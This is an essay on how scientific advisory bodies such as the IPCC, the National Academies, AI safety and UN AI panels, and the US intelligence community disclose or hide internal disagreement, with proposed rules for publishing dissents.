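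The letter *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), published in *Science*, called several of Oppenheimer and colleagues' statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the working group to understate the risk. The letter has a point, since the summary's text stated what the range in its table omitted. Later reports gave higher projections. The 2013 report projected a rise of 26 to 82 centimetres by the last two decades of the century. The 2021 report projected 28 to 101 centimetres by 2100, and said that nearly 2 metres was possible if emissions were very high and the ice sheets shrank unusually fast. Some of the increase is due to better models and newer observations, so it only partly supports the critics.

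Line-by-line approval probably had little to do with the 2007 range. The climate scientist James Hansen, who also thought the range too low, blamed "scientific reticence" among the experts, and the chapter's authors had already set aside the uncertain work on ice sheets. A panel of scientists with no governments involved could easily have published the same numbers. Hulme suggests that a formal survey of individual experts would have helped by making their disagreement explicit. Publishing each expert's worst-case estimate would show how the experts differed, as publishing a committee's votes does.

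### Caution as a habit

Scientists may lean towards unalarming estimates even when nobody asks them to agree. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, call this "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that IPCC assessments of the physical science have under-predicted at least some important features of global warming, and have over-predicted less often. Their cases include the thinning of the Arctic ozone layer and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They suggest the cause is the professional norm that scientists should be restrained, sceptical and unemotional.

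If Brysse and colleagues are right, abolishing consensus would only partly cure the bias, since a scientist writing alone would have the same habits. A larger problem is that they picked cases to illustrate a tendency and did not score every projection the panel has made. Oppenheimer also co-wrote the paper, so it isn't a fully independent check on his earlier criticism. Other climate scientists dispute that the field has generally underestimated warming. In a Science Feedback review of a newspaper article that made this claim, Alexis Berg of Harvard wrote that scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

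### The graph that governments removed in 2014

Governments cut material from the 2014 summary on reducing emissions, including a graph of greenhouse gas emissions by countries' income group and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, had worked. Countries were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and several governments did not want an approved IPCC document to affect those talks. According to De Pryck, some frustrated authors said the document had become a summary by policymakers rather than for them.

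The emissions figures by income group stayed in the longer report, which governments do not edit line by line. The disagreement was political, over how to classify countries, and as far as the published accounts show, scientists did not dispute the emissions data. The summary therefore left out both the disagreement among governments and a finding that the authors supported. The rules on differing views didn't help, because they offer no text to dissent from once everyone agrees to delete a graph.

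Governments can also make a summary express too much doubt. In the panel's early years, observers recorded many attempts by Saudi Arabia and the United States to delay action by focusing the panel on the remaining uncertainties. Adding a caveat to a well-supported sentence makes scientists look more divided than they are.

It isn't clear how often approval changes what a summary conveys. De Pryck relies on her own observations, participants' accounts and other researchers' case studies, and Hulme writes that little systematic attention has gone to how the IPCC constructs its consensus. Researchers could study the question by comparing the summary submitted for approval with the approved version, because the IPCC, unlike the National Academies, publishes its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies once a report is finished.

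### Why governments approve the text at all

Defenders of line-by-line approval say it commits governments to the findings. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told a United Nations summit in 2009 that governments had approved the panel's latest report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". Diplomats generally expect nobody to reopen an approved statement in later climate negotiations. The IPCC (2010) also listed word-by-word approval among four things that keep its assessments faithful to the science, along with balanced author teams, thorough coverage of the research and two rounds of review. The UN's biodiversity panel and other bodies have copied the method, and panels on AI risk have had to decide whether to do so.

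Approval commits governments less than Pachauri implied. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5 degrees of warming, then had a statement added to the minutes that its approval was not an endorsement of all the findings. A few weeks later it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a UN decision to "welcome" the report. Still, a government finds it awkward to argue in court against a text it approved, and campaigners now cite the summaries as evidence in lawsuits against governments. International courts have also cited IPCC findings in their rulings.

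This arrangement sacrifices some content for compliance. Researchers quoted by De Pryck would keep it but either publicize the chapters and scientists' technical summaries more, or move the most political questions into a separate process without governments. Hulme reports a different proposal, that the panel should help experts write minority reports. Supporters think this would show readers that the procedure was fair.

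Hulme also explains why the panel's reliance on consensus is risky. If a report has authority because scientists agree, pointing to a few qualified dissenters seems to refute it.

### Five authors and a rival report

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report that questioned mainstream findings about the harm done by greenhouse gases. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had personally chosen its five authors, all known critics of the mainstream view. One was John Christy, a lead author of the IPCC's 2001 report on the physical science. The EPA relied heavily on the report when it proposed cancelling its 2009 "endangerment finding", the formal decision that greenhouse gases threaten human health. Most federal climate rules depend on that finding.

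The National Academies responded in September with a report of their own, which they paid for themselves. Harvey and Waldman (2025), in *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*, describe how each group worked:

| | Energy Department | National Academies |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 5, chosen by the Secretary | 16, chosen by the Academies |
| Range of backgrounds | All known critics of mainstream climate science | Climate and health scientists, engineers, a former Chevron fellow and a former oil industry consultant |
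| Public comment | After the draft came out | Before drafting, from over 200 people and organisations |
| Reviewers | Not named | Named, including an official from Trump's first administration |

The Academies' committee concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate when the EPA made it and that the evidence had since grown stronger. The chair of the House Oversight Committee, James Comer, had already called the study a "blatant partisan act".

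Wright picked his five authors knowing what they thought, so sixteen authors against five is not a vote in Condorcet's sense. Comparing the procedures is more useful, and it strongly favours the Academies, because their committee included people with a reason to resist its conclusion and outsiders could see who had checked the work. News readers might still conclude only that two official reports disagree, and Aklin and Urpelainen's survey experiment suggests that this could weaken support for climate policy.

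On 17 September, the day the Academies' report came out, federal judge William Young ruled that the Energy Department had not followed the transparency law for advisory committees. Two environmental groups had brought the case. The department had argued that the law didn't apply because the five authors had only reviewed the literature, and Young wrote that this "borders on sophistry". But he refused to stop the EPA from considering the department's report.

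By the time the EPA repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026, it was relying mainly on the legal argument that the Clean Air Act does not give it the power to limit vehicle emissions because of global climate change. It had also shifted from scientific to legal arguments in the soot case. The EPA's reliance on law makes it hard to say that either report determined the outcome, although the Academies' reply may have made the scientific argument less attractive to defend in court.

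A minority report inside the IPCC seems unlikely to have prevented the rival report, since the administration wanted support for a decision it already favoured. But the IPCC's rules require authors to record only scientifically valid views, and the authors judge which views qualify. People whose views they reject have no official place to reply, which gives a sympathetic government an excuse to provide one.

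### A panel that can't agree on its timetable

The consensus rule now threatens the panel's next assessment. Governments have tried six times since 2024 to set publication dates for the three working groups' reports, most recently in Addis Ababa in October 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) lists Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus as wanting the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to appear in 2029. That would be too late for the 2028 "global stocktake", which reviews progress under the Paris Agreement. AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026) reports that ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island countries signed a letter criticising "those whose entrenched interests are at odds with reducing greenhouse gases".

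The countries asking for delay give reasons that some of their opponents also accept. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which reports on UN environmental meetings, noted that both camps say they want developing countries to participate more fully. In *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, says that a very fast process "wouldn't be inclusive". Kenya's position is easier to take at face value than a large oil exporter's, though outsiders can't measure how sincere either is. They can see who holds which view because the Bulletin's reporters attend the meetings and name countries. Readers of an approved summary rarely learn as much about who objected to a sentence.

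The United States, the IPCC's biggest funder, has largely stopped taking part in the panel's debates. In February 2025 the administration withdrew its officials and federal scientists from the panel's talks, according to Business Standard's *IPCC gathers in China to draft outlines of seventh assessment report*. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from the IPCC along with dozens of other international bodies. In 2018 his government approved a summary and recorded its reservations, but future summaries won't commit it even to that extent.

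Under the panel's principles, if governments can't reach consensus on a procedural question, they decide it under the general regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, which provide for votes. A publication date looks like a procedural question, so a vote could end the deadlock. But governments have so far chosen to postpone the decision, perhaps because a country that loses a vote on the timetable might be less willing to approve the reports. In March 2026 they also postponed a review of the principles, according to the IPCC. The October session ended without a timetable or a budget. When it resumed online in December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 and left the timetable for their next meeting, in Singapore in March, as Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026) reports.

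## How do international panels on AI risk report their disagreements now?

Experts settle the wording of reports from the two main international panels on AI, the International AI Safety Report and the United Nations panel. Governments do not approve the text line by line, as they do at the IPCC. Both panels were instructed from the start to show where experts disagree, and so far they have mostly done so with phrases like "some experts". Readers learn that a disagreement exists, and sometimes the reasons for it, but not how many experts take each side or who they are.

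### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and chose Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. Bengio writes in the report that the IPCC inspired the project. Unlike at the IPCC, one scientist makes the final decisions.

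The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first two editions, an interim one in May 2024 and a full one in January 2025. The chair had the final decision on the scope, the writers and the wording. Each country at the summit nominated one member of an advisory panel, as did the UN, and the panel commented on drafts. If its members disagreed, the rules prescribed three steps:

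1. The chair and the secretariat try to bring them to consensus.
2. If that fails, the chair decides.
3. Members who still disagree with the near-final text may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The third step allows a small minority report, but only from the governments' nominees, not from the scientists who write the chapters. The IPCC also gives its authors no such right, while the US National Academies reserve dissent for authors.

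It isn't clear whether the right to a footnote still exists, because the rules covered only the first two editions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the writers considered reviewers' comments and used them "where appropriate", but their account of the process doesn't mention footnotes or an appendix for advisers who disagreed.

More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated an adviser (Bengio and colleagues). According to a notice at the front, the text doesn't necessarily reflect the views of the governments, the chair, or any writer or adviser. This is reasonable for a summary of other people's research, but it means readers can't tell from the list of contributors which parts of the report each person accepts. The senior advisers include Geoffrey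 Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects society to absorb AI gradually, as it did earlier technologies.

On jobs, the 2026 edition reports that some economists expect new work to replace lost jobs, while others expect automation to reduce employment and wages. It states each view in a clause and does not estimate how many economists hold it.

Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress up to 2030 could "slow or plateau", continue at its current rate or "accelerate dramatically", without mentioning what the experts themselves expect. They write that shortages of data or energy could slow progress, while AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up. Someone who expects a plateau and someone who expects dramatic acceleration could both accept this statement, so a minister can't tell whether the contributors all find the three outcomes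 plausible or have split into three camps.

Earlier editions of the *International AI Safety Report* drew more attention to disagreement among the contributors than the 2026 edition does. When the 2024 edition came out, the UK government told readers that areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent are highlighted". The 96 contributors to the 2025 edition wrote that they still disagreed about what AI can do, how risky it is and how to reduce the risks. The page that introduces the 2026 edition has no similar statement about disagreement.

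The 2026 edition also leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition covered. The writers narrowed its scope partly to complement the UN panel's work. They therefore no longer have to weigh many of AI's present harms against its possible future ones, one of the questions AI experts argue about most.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed its 40 members from a list that the Secretary-General drew up after more than 2,600 people applied. Members serve in a personal capacity, and their findings don't need the UN's approval, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

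The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, less than four months after the panel first met. It describes the panel's mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements".

The mandate didn't specify how to do this. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution instead. The panel's leaders therefore had to write its rules of procedure themselves, whereas member governments wrote the IPCC's. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to guide the panel's administration, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

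The preliminary report mentions a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. It doesn't define consensus or give members a way to record a dissent. Instead, a notice describes the text as "a broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

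Readers learn very little from the notice. Suppose the report makes 100 separate claims, and each member has a 98% chance of accepting each one, independently of the others. A member then has only a 13% chance of accepting all 100, so about five of the 40 would endorse the whole report. The notice would be true of this panel, whose members agree about almost everything, and also of a panel in which 15 members rejected the report's warnings about losing control of AI.

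### Did the UN panel smooth over its differences?

In a February 2026 discussion transcribed in Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance* (2026), Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, said that AI scientists, unlike climate scientists, don't always agree even on how to interpret existing research. He thought a report should recognise "the uncertainty and the divergences that exist".

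A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had presented a "smoothed broad consensus" without explaining how it decides when members disagree or what it does with minority positions. They also noted that the report's emphasis on the most advanced AI and on catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Readers can't tell whether the panel judged these topics most important or covered them because its members study them.

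Tucker and colleagues quote the notice as "no member endorses every point", but the original wording is weaker and allows that some or all members do. Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, as the article discloses, so she is not an opponent of having one.

The best evidence for their complaint is how the United Nations report treats elections. One passage describes several recent cases, including one in Romania, where the constitutional court annulled a presidential election. It says that "some experts" link such cases to AI-enabled interference, while others "contest that characterization". But an earlier section states without qualification that there are "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced" by deepfakes of candidates. Someone who read only the earlier section wouldn't know that experts dispute this.

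The report's handling of economics is better. Its authors write that forecasts "span an order of magnitude", and they lay out the range:

| Forecast | Projected effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Conservative | Productivity less than 1% higher over ten years |
| Intermediate | GDP 5–7% higher over ten years |
| Full automation | Output roughly ten times higher, with wages falling sharply |

A footnote then describes a large survey of economists, AI researchers and other forecasters, who gave separate answers for different speeds of AI progress. Most of the disagreement was "within scenarios, not between them", meaning that experts who assume the same speed of progress still disagree about what it will do to productivity. A minister could learn more from this footnote than from a vote count, because it shows that settling how fast AI will improve wouldn't settle the argument.

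The survey's headline figure is less reliable, because the main text gives 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to American productivity growth by 2030, while the footnote gives it as total productivity growth. If the footnote is right, the economists expect much less from AI than the main text suggests.

The panel may have explained away a disagreement about jobs. One study found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while a Danish study found almost no effect. It treats the gap as evidence that the same technology has different effects in different countries. That may well be true, but the studies also used different data and methods, and economists could disagree about which result to believe.

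Only the two co-chairs' own views accompanied the report. In the United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio said that science can't guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm". Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, said that the risks, including those to "our species", were too high. The two also published a separate personal message. Other members could give interviews, but the release quotes none of them, so a less worried member had no comparable platform.

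Two international panels have reached similar conclusions, but they share people and evidence, which limits how much reassurance governments can take from the agreement. Bengio leads or co-leads both. The 2026 safety report's author list includes UN panel members Teresa Ludermir, Bernhard Schölkopf and Balaraman Ravindran, as well as Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. The UN panel also cites the safety report repeatedly as evidence. In Condorcet's terms, the two reports count for much less than two independent votes.

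Tucker and colleagues are right about the procedure, because nothing the panel has published explains how a member could register a dissent. They are only partly right about the content, since the economics section shows disagreement. The panel also had about three months to write the report, and its first full report is due in 2027.

### A European panel that votes

The EU has set up a scientific panel of up to 60 experts to help enforce its AI Act, and the panel has voting rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of members to support sending the EU's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose AI model, but only a third to support a request for information from an AI company. On a full panel, 31 members could therefore issue an alert over the objections of 29, and 20 could request information that the other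 40 thought unnecessary, though the AI Office can refuse the request.

The European Commission also requires the panel's own rules to cover voting, including a "silence procedure" in which a proposal passes unless someone objects in time, much as it does at the IPCC.

### Metzinger's public objection

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members came from companies, universities and campaign groups, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines had no place for dissent. Like the UN panel, the group included a notice that members supported the overall framework but didn't necessarily agree with every statement.

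Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He and a colleague had spent months drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. According to Metzinger, the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and some other members then insisted on dropping the term "red lines", and the published text refers to "critical concerns" instead.

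Metzinger gave his name, his reasons and an account of the drafting, far more than the group's notice gave. But readers of the guidelines wouldn't come across his objection, and newspaper readers got only his side, without a reply like the one the Institute of Medicine printed beside Deborah Stone's dissent. Metzinger still considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. The dispute was about how far they should go, which a reader who saw only the headline could easily have missed.

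### Forecasts by name and forecasts as a spread

Forecasters publish their disagreements more precisely than the panels do. The AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit, is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI overtaking human researchers. Its authors signed the story together but also give separate forecasts. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for human-level AI from 2028, when the story came out in April 2025, to around 2030 that November.

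The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimates that the length of task AI systems can complete is doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. The UN panel gives a range of 4 to 7 months. Their forecasts are weak evidence of expert opinion in general, though, because the forecasters work together and chose each other.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, repeatedly puts the same questions to a large panel of experts and to "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. It publishes the spread of their answers without tying each answer to a name. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert sees an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert sees an even chance of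 it happening by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. An expert who gave exactly the median answers would therefore see about a 40% chance of it by 2050.

These dates aren't directly comparable with Kokotajlo's because the institute used a demanding definition, asking about systems that outperform a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Outsiders can also check numerical forecasts against later results, which they can't do with a statement like "some experts expect rapid progress." If the forecasts are published with names, outsiders can check individual experts too. The institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

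In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues used the institute's research to give policymakers more specific forecasts. Those forecasts reflect the views of the people the institute surveyed, so readers still can't tell how the report's own 100 or more contributors are divided.

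## How should an AI risk panel disclose its internal disagreement?

The main AI panels say that "some experts" hold a view, but not how many, and often not why. A panel that wanted to disclose more would have to decide whether to publish numbers, names or reasons, where to print them, and who could change them. Nobody has compared these options on the same panel, so the evidence comes from other kinds of institutions, and several of the choices are matters of judgement.

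### Twenty estimates of one risk

Suppose twenty experts estimate the probability that AI will help cause a severe harm, such as an attack that kills thousands of people, in the next ten years. Twelve say 2%, five say 15% and three say 50%. The median is 2%. The mean is about 12%, an estimate none of them gave. Some forecasters average the logarithms of the odds instead, which here gives about 6%.

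The choice of figure could change a decision. Suppose a minister could prevent the harm by spending 5% of what the harm would cost. The spending is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 5%, so a minister who saw only the median would refuse and one who saw only the mean would pay. Here are five ways to report the same twenty answers.

| What the panel publishes | What a minister would probably take from it |
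|---|---|
| Consensus sentence: "Severe harm is unlikely but cannot be ruled out." | The experts agree and the risk is small. There is no number to compare with 5%. |
| Range: "Members' estimates run from 2% to 50%." | The experts don't know. The midpoint, 26%, is about twice the mean. |
| Full spread: "Twelve members said 2%, five said 15% and three said 50%." | Most members think the risk is too low to justify the spending, but eight don't. |
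| Vote on whether the probability exceeds 5%: 12 to 8 against | The panel advises against spending the money, though not by much. |
| Minority statement by the three who said 50% | Somebody has a specific argument for a high risk, and the others should answer it. |

All twenty members could sign the consensus sentence and mean very different things by it. *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for analysts, defines "unlikely" as 20% to 45%, and none of the twenty estimates falls in that range. On the same scale, the three groups would have to write "almost no chance", "very unlikely" and "roughly even chance".

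A 20-member panel's probability estimates might range from 2% to 50%, with 17 members at 20% or below. Publishing only the range would hide that majority, because the range would be the same if one member had said 2% and nineteen had said 50%. The result of a vote depends on the threshold. This panel would vote 20 to 0 that the probability exceeds 1%, and 17 to 3 that it doesn't exceed 20%, so whoever drafts the question has a lot of influence over the answer.

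The full spread of estimates is the most useful to the minister, who can justify spending the money without believing the three pessimists. Even leaving out the five members in the middle, anyone who gives the three more than about a 6% chance of being right, and otherwise trusts the twelve, should put the overall probability above 5%.

But the spread doesn't explain why the members disagree. The three might know of a weakness in AI companies' safeguards that the others haven't considered, or they might count milder harms as severe. A minority statement would give their reasons, but without the numbers it could make three members look like half the panel, so the two work best together. Before asking for estimates, the panel also has to define the harm and the period, and tell members what to assume about future laws. Otherwise twenty people will answer slightly different questions, and the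 spread will exaggerate their disagreement.

### A dissent missing from the public version

In October 2002 the US Congress was about to vote on whether to authorise war with Iraq. Senators had asked for a National Intelligence Estimate of Iraq's weapons, the most formal joint assessment the intelligence agencies produce. The agencies delivered a classified version on 1 October after about four weeks' work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*. The CIA then released a shorter white paper to the public.

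The classified October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq, parts of which the White House released as *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), identified the agencies that disagreed. The CIA's public white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), disclosed much less about the disagreement.

| Claim | Dissent in the classified estimate | What the public read |
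|---|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme | The State Department's intelligence bureau found the evidence inadequate | "Most analysts" thought so |
| Iraq wanted aluminium tubes to enrich uranium | The Energy Department and the State Department's bureau disagreed; the bureau thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets | "Some" thought the tubes were for conventional weapons |
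| Iraq was building drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons | The Air Force's intelligence director thought they were mainly for reconnaissance | "Most analysts" thought they were probably for biological weapons |

The CIA also told the public that all intelligence experts agreed Iraq was "seeking nuclear weapons". This was only loosely true. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted them and saw signs of at least a limited effort, but it did not think the evidence showed a full programme.

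The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares the classified and public versions of the 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The public version dropped "we judge" and "we assess" from five main findings, so opinions read as facts. It also dropped a box rating the agencies' confidence in their judgements. Senator Jay Rockefeller said the changes all made Iraq look more dangerous, but Carnegie found a few that did the opposite. For example, the CIA left out a claim that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological weapons.

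Nobody has shown that one person set out to remove the doubts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, officials told Senate investigators that they had cut "we" for "purely stylistic reasons", because they expected the paper to represent the whole government. They had also merged the estimate with a white paper begun months earlier. After a year, the investigators still didn't fully understand how the two versions came to differ.

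The Senate committee later concluded that the tubes were for rockets, as the dissenters had thought. The phrase "most analysts" had hidden who the dissenters were. The Energy Department had the government's centrifuge experts, and the Air Force had the main responsibility for analysing drone technology. If the CIA had published only a count of agencies, without names, readers still wouldn't have known that the dissenters had this expertise.

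The Iraq case is strong evidence that a public summary can misrepresent a divided body, but weaker evidence that printing the dissents would have changed the decision. Members of Congress could read the classified version and most voted for war, though Bob Graham, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that reading it led him to vote against. Publishing dissents also could not have corrected the errors that all the agencies shared. In the released judgements, no agency disputed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. In 2005 a presidential commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements, as the Arms Control Association reported.

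### Seven choices

The table shows one possible design for a panel of about twenty people. "Case evidence" means an example of something going well or badly at a real institution, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

| Choice | Suggested rule | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of disagreement | Record it for each main finding | Case evidence from Iraq |
| Form | Full spread of estimates, plus written reasons | The arithmetic above, and judgement |
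| Names | On written statements only | Mixed evidence, so mostly judgement |
| Place | Numbers and a one-sentence dissent in the summary, reasons in an appendix | Case evidence from Iraq |
| Support needed | One member for the appendix, three for the summary | Judgement |
| Reply | One reply from the majority, at the same length | Judgement, with precedents |
| Editing | Only the dissenters may change their statement | Case evidence from Iraq |

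A single vote on a whole report is quick, but it forces members to accept or reject everything in it. In the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq, the Energy Department agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme but disagreed about the aluminium tubes, which a yes-or-no vote on the estimate could not have shown. Recording every member's view of every claim would be unmanageable, since forty members and 100 claims make 4,000 answers. A panel could instead record members' views on its main findings only. Ten findings and twenty members make 200 answers, which a short questionnaire could collect, though ten is a guess at how many findings readers would tolerate.

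Members could fill in a questionnaire before their first discussion and again at the end, and the panel could publish the spread of answers each time. If estimates that ranged from 2% to 50% at the start all ended up at 5%, readers would know that the discussion had changed members' minds, which they can't see at present. They still wouldn't know whether good arguments or social pressure caused the change.

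The hardest choice is whether to name members. Publishing each member's estimate by name would let outsiders check forecasters' records and notice if everyone with ties to AI companies gave a low figure. But publicity made discussion among the Federal Reserve's members more scripted and made committees in laboratory experiments worse at pooling information. As a compromise, the panel could publish unsigned estimates and signed statements. It could also release the names on the estimates after five years, though the Fed's experience suggests that people would still worry about publication.

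An appendix gives dissenters room to explain without making the panel's main message harder to follow. But many people read only the summary, and others will shorten it further. The State Department's objection was also missing from some later reports, including a December 2002 CIA analysis of Iraq's weapons declaration, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The public first saw the dissents in the July 2003 release (National Security Archive, 2004), about four months after the invasion. The count and one sentence of the dissent should therefore appear wherever the finding does, including in the press release.

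The number of members required to file a minority statement is a matter of judgement. A lone member may be the only one to notice an error the others share, and the National Academies let one person dissent. But if twenty members each wrote 5,000 words, the appendix would be as long as a book. The EU's AI panel needs the support of a third of its members to ask a company for information. A similar rule here would require seven of the twenty, so neither the three who said 50% nor the five who said 15% could publish a statement on their own. Three seems a reasonable threshold for the summary, as long as a single member can still publish a statement in the appendix.

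The majority should have a chance to answer a dissent, as the Institute of Medicine's committee did when it replied to Deborah Stone. Readers can then see which points the majority disputes and which it leaves unanswered. A reply also gives the majority the last word, so dissenters could see it before publication and correct factual errors. One round of this is probably enough.

Most importantly, the majority, the chair, the secretariat and the sponsors should be unable to alter or omit a dissent. Reviewers can comment on it, and its authors can decide whether to make changes. The Los Angeles Times reports that neither the CIA's director nor the official who oversaw the estimate could explain who added the words "potentially against the US Homeland" to the Iraq white paper's sentence on biological weapons. Publishing a log that names who made each change to the summary would take almost no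 effort.

American reforms have left this gap partly open. The law requires the council that produces the estimates to include agencies' alternative views "whenever the Council considers appropriate", the Congressional Research Service notes. The 2005 commission recommended formal procedures for analysts to file dissents, but agency heads would still have decided whether to pass them on, an official told The Washington Times (2005). In *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote*, Carlin (2005), a former head of the north-east Asia division in the State Department's bureau, wrote that flagging disagreement for policymakers "rarely seems to work", although the agencies had long claimed to value it. Under the current standards, analysts should bring significant differences between agencies to readers' attention, and can complain in confidence to an ombudsman. These provisions help, but they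 give an analyst no right to a printed dissent.

### Two published proposals

In April 2025, while governments were negotiating the UN panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a structure with two levels. A committee of 15 to 20 independent experts would write an annual report by consensus, with a norm of including "all credible positions". A council of 40 governments would then review it under these rules:

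- Any government on the council could add a footnote recording its dissent.
- Changing the experts' wording would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 governments.
- The council would approve the report by consensus if possible, and otherwise by two-thirds.
- Separate councils for industry and civil society could each add a footnote, but only if all their members agreed.

At the IPCC, a few governments can force a deletion, but under the Oxford plan a deletion would take 27 votes, and governments that lost the vote could only add a footnote. Morse and colleagues compare these footnotes to the reservations that countries attach to treaties. A single government could register its objection without delaying a yearly report.

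The Oxford plan has two weaknesses as a way of disclosing scientific disagreement. The footnotes are reserved for governments, so an expert whose view was rejected would depend on colleagues to treat it as credible. And 27 governments could rewrite a sentence that every expert supported, whereas IPCC authors can block wording that contradicts their chapters. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) warn in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* that government involvement can soften the IPCC's summaries even with that protection. As a partial safeguard, the plan would have working groups publish their own reports as preliminary drafts, so readers could compare them with what the council approved.

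Governments didn't create the council, but the footnote could still be useful if the right to add one passed to the UN panel's experts.

Tucker and colleagues proposed five changes after the UN panel's preliminary report came out:

1. Publish the method for reaching conclusions, including what counts as consensus and what happens to minority positions.
2. Publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation, the evidence received and the replies to expert feedback.
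3. Set out competing views and the basis for each, with consistent language about confidence.
4. Publish every member's interests, and have a standing committee that can exclude members with conflicts.
5. Pool donors' money, and separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with policy aims of its own.

The panel could make the first three changes itself, while the last two need governments and the UN. Unlike the Oxford footnotes, the list covers interests and funding, but it doesn't specify whether a minority position would be published with the number of people who hold it, their names or their own wording. "Records of deliberation" could mean anything from a page of notes to a transcript, and the Fed's experience is a reason to publish only notes. Publishing the replies to feedback carries less risk, because people have time to think before writing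 them.

### Objections

Unsigned estimates give some protection to members who may fear their employers or governments. Oweke points out that some large technology companies have faced accusations of suppressing employees' unfavourable research, and that UN bodies compete with each other for mandates and money. A company researcher who thinks the risk is 50% can include that number in the published spread and let a university colleague sign the statement. Anonymity would also protect a researcher who says 2% to please an employer. The panel could publish separate spreads for members with and without industry ties, if each group were large enough to keep individuals anonymous. These measures help little on a small panel whose members have already given interviews.

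Companies or campaigners could also use a dissent to manufacture doubt. The survey experiment on sceptical scientists and environmental policy gives this worry some support. The Congressional Research Service reports a similar concern that politicians might "cherry pick" from intelligence estimates. In the example, a company could accurately quote only the twelve, and a campaign group only the three. Publishing the spread next to every dissent wouldn't prevent selective quotation, but it would let a journalist quickly check a quotation against the full range of views. The panel could also require dissenters to cite their evidence, declare their funding and name a result that would change their minds.

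A government that appoints a panel's members can pack it with doubters, and no disclosure rule will fix that. Suppressing dissent also does harm, as the leaks from the European Central Bank suggest. Whether publishing dissent is worth the extra doubt it creates is a judgement that depends on how often minorities turn out to be right, which nobody has measured for AI.

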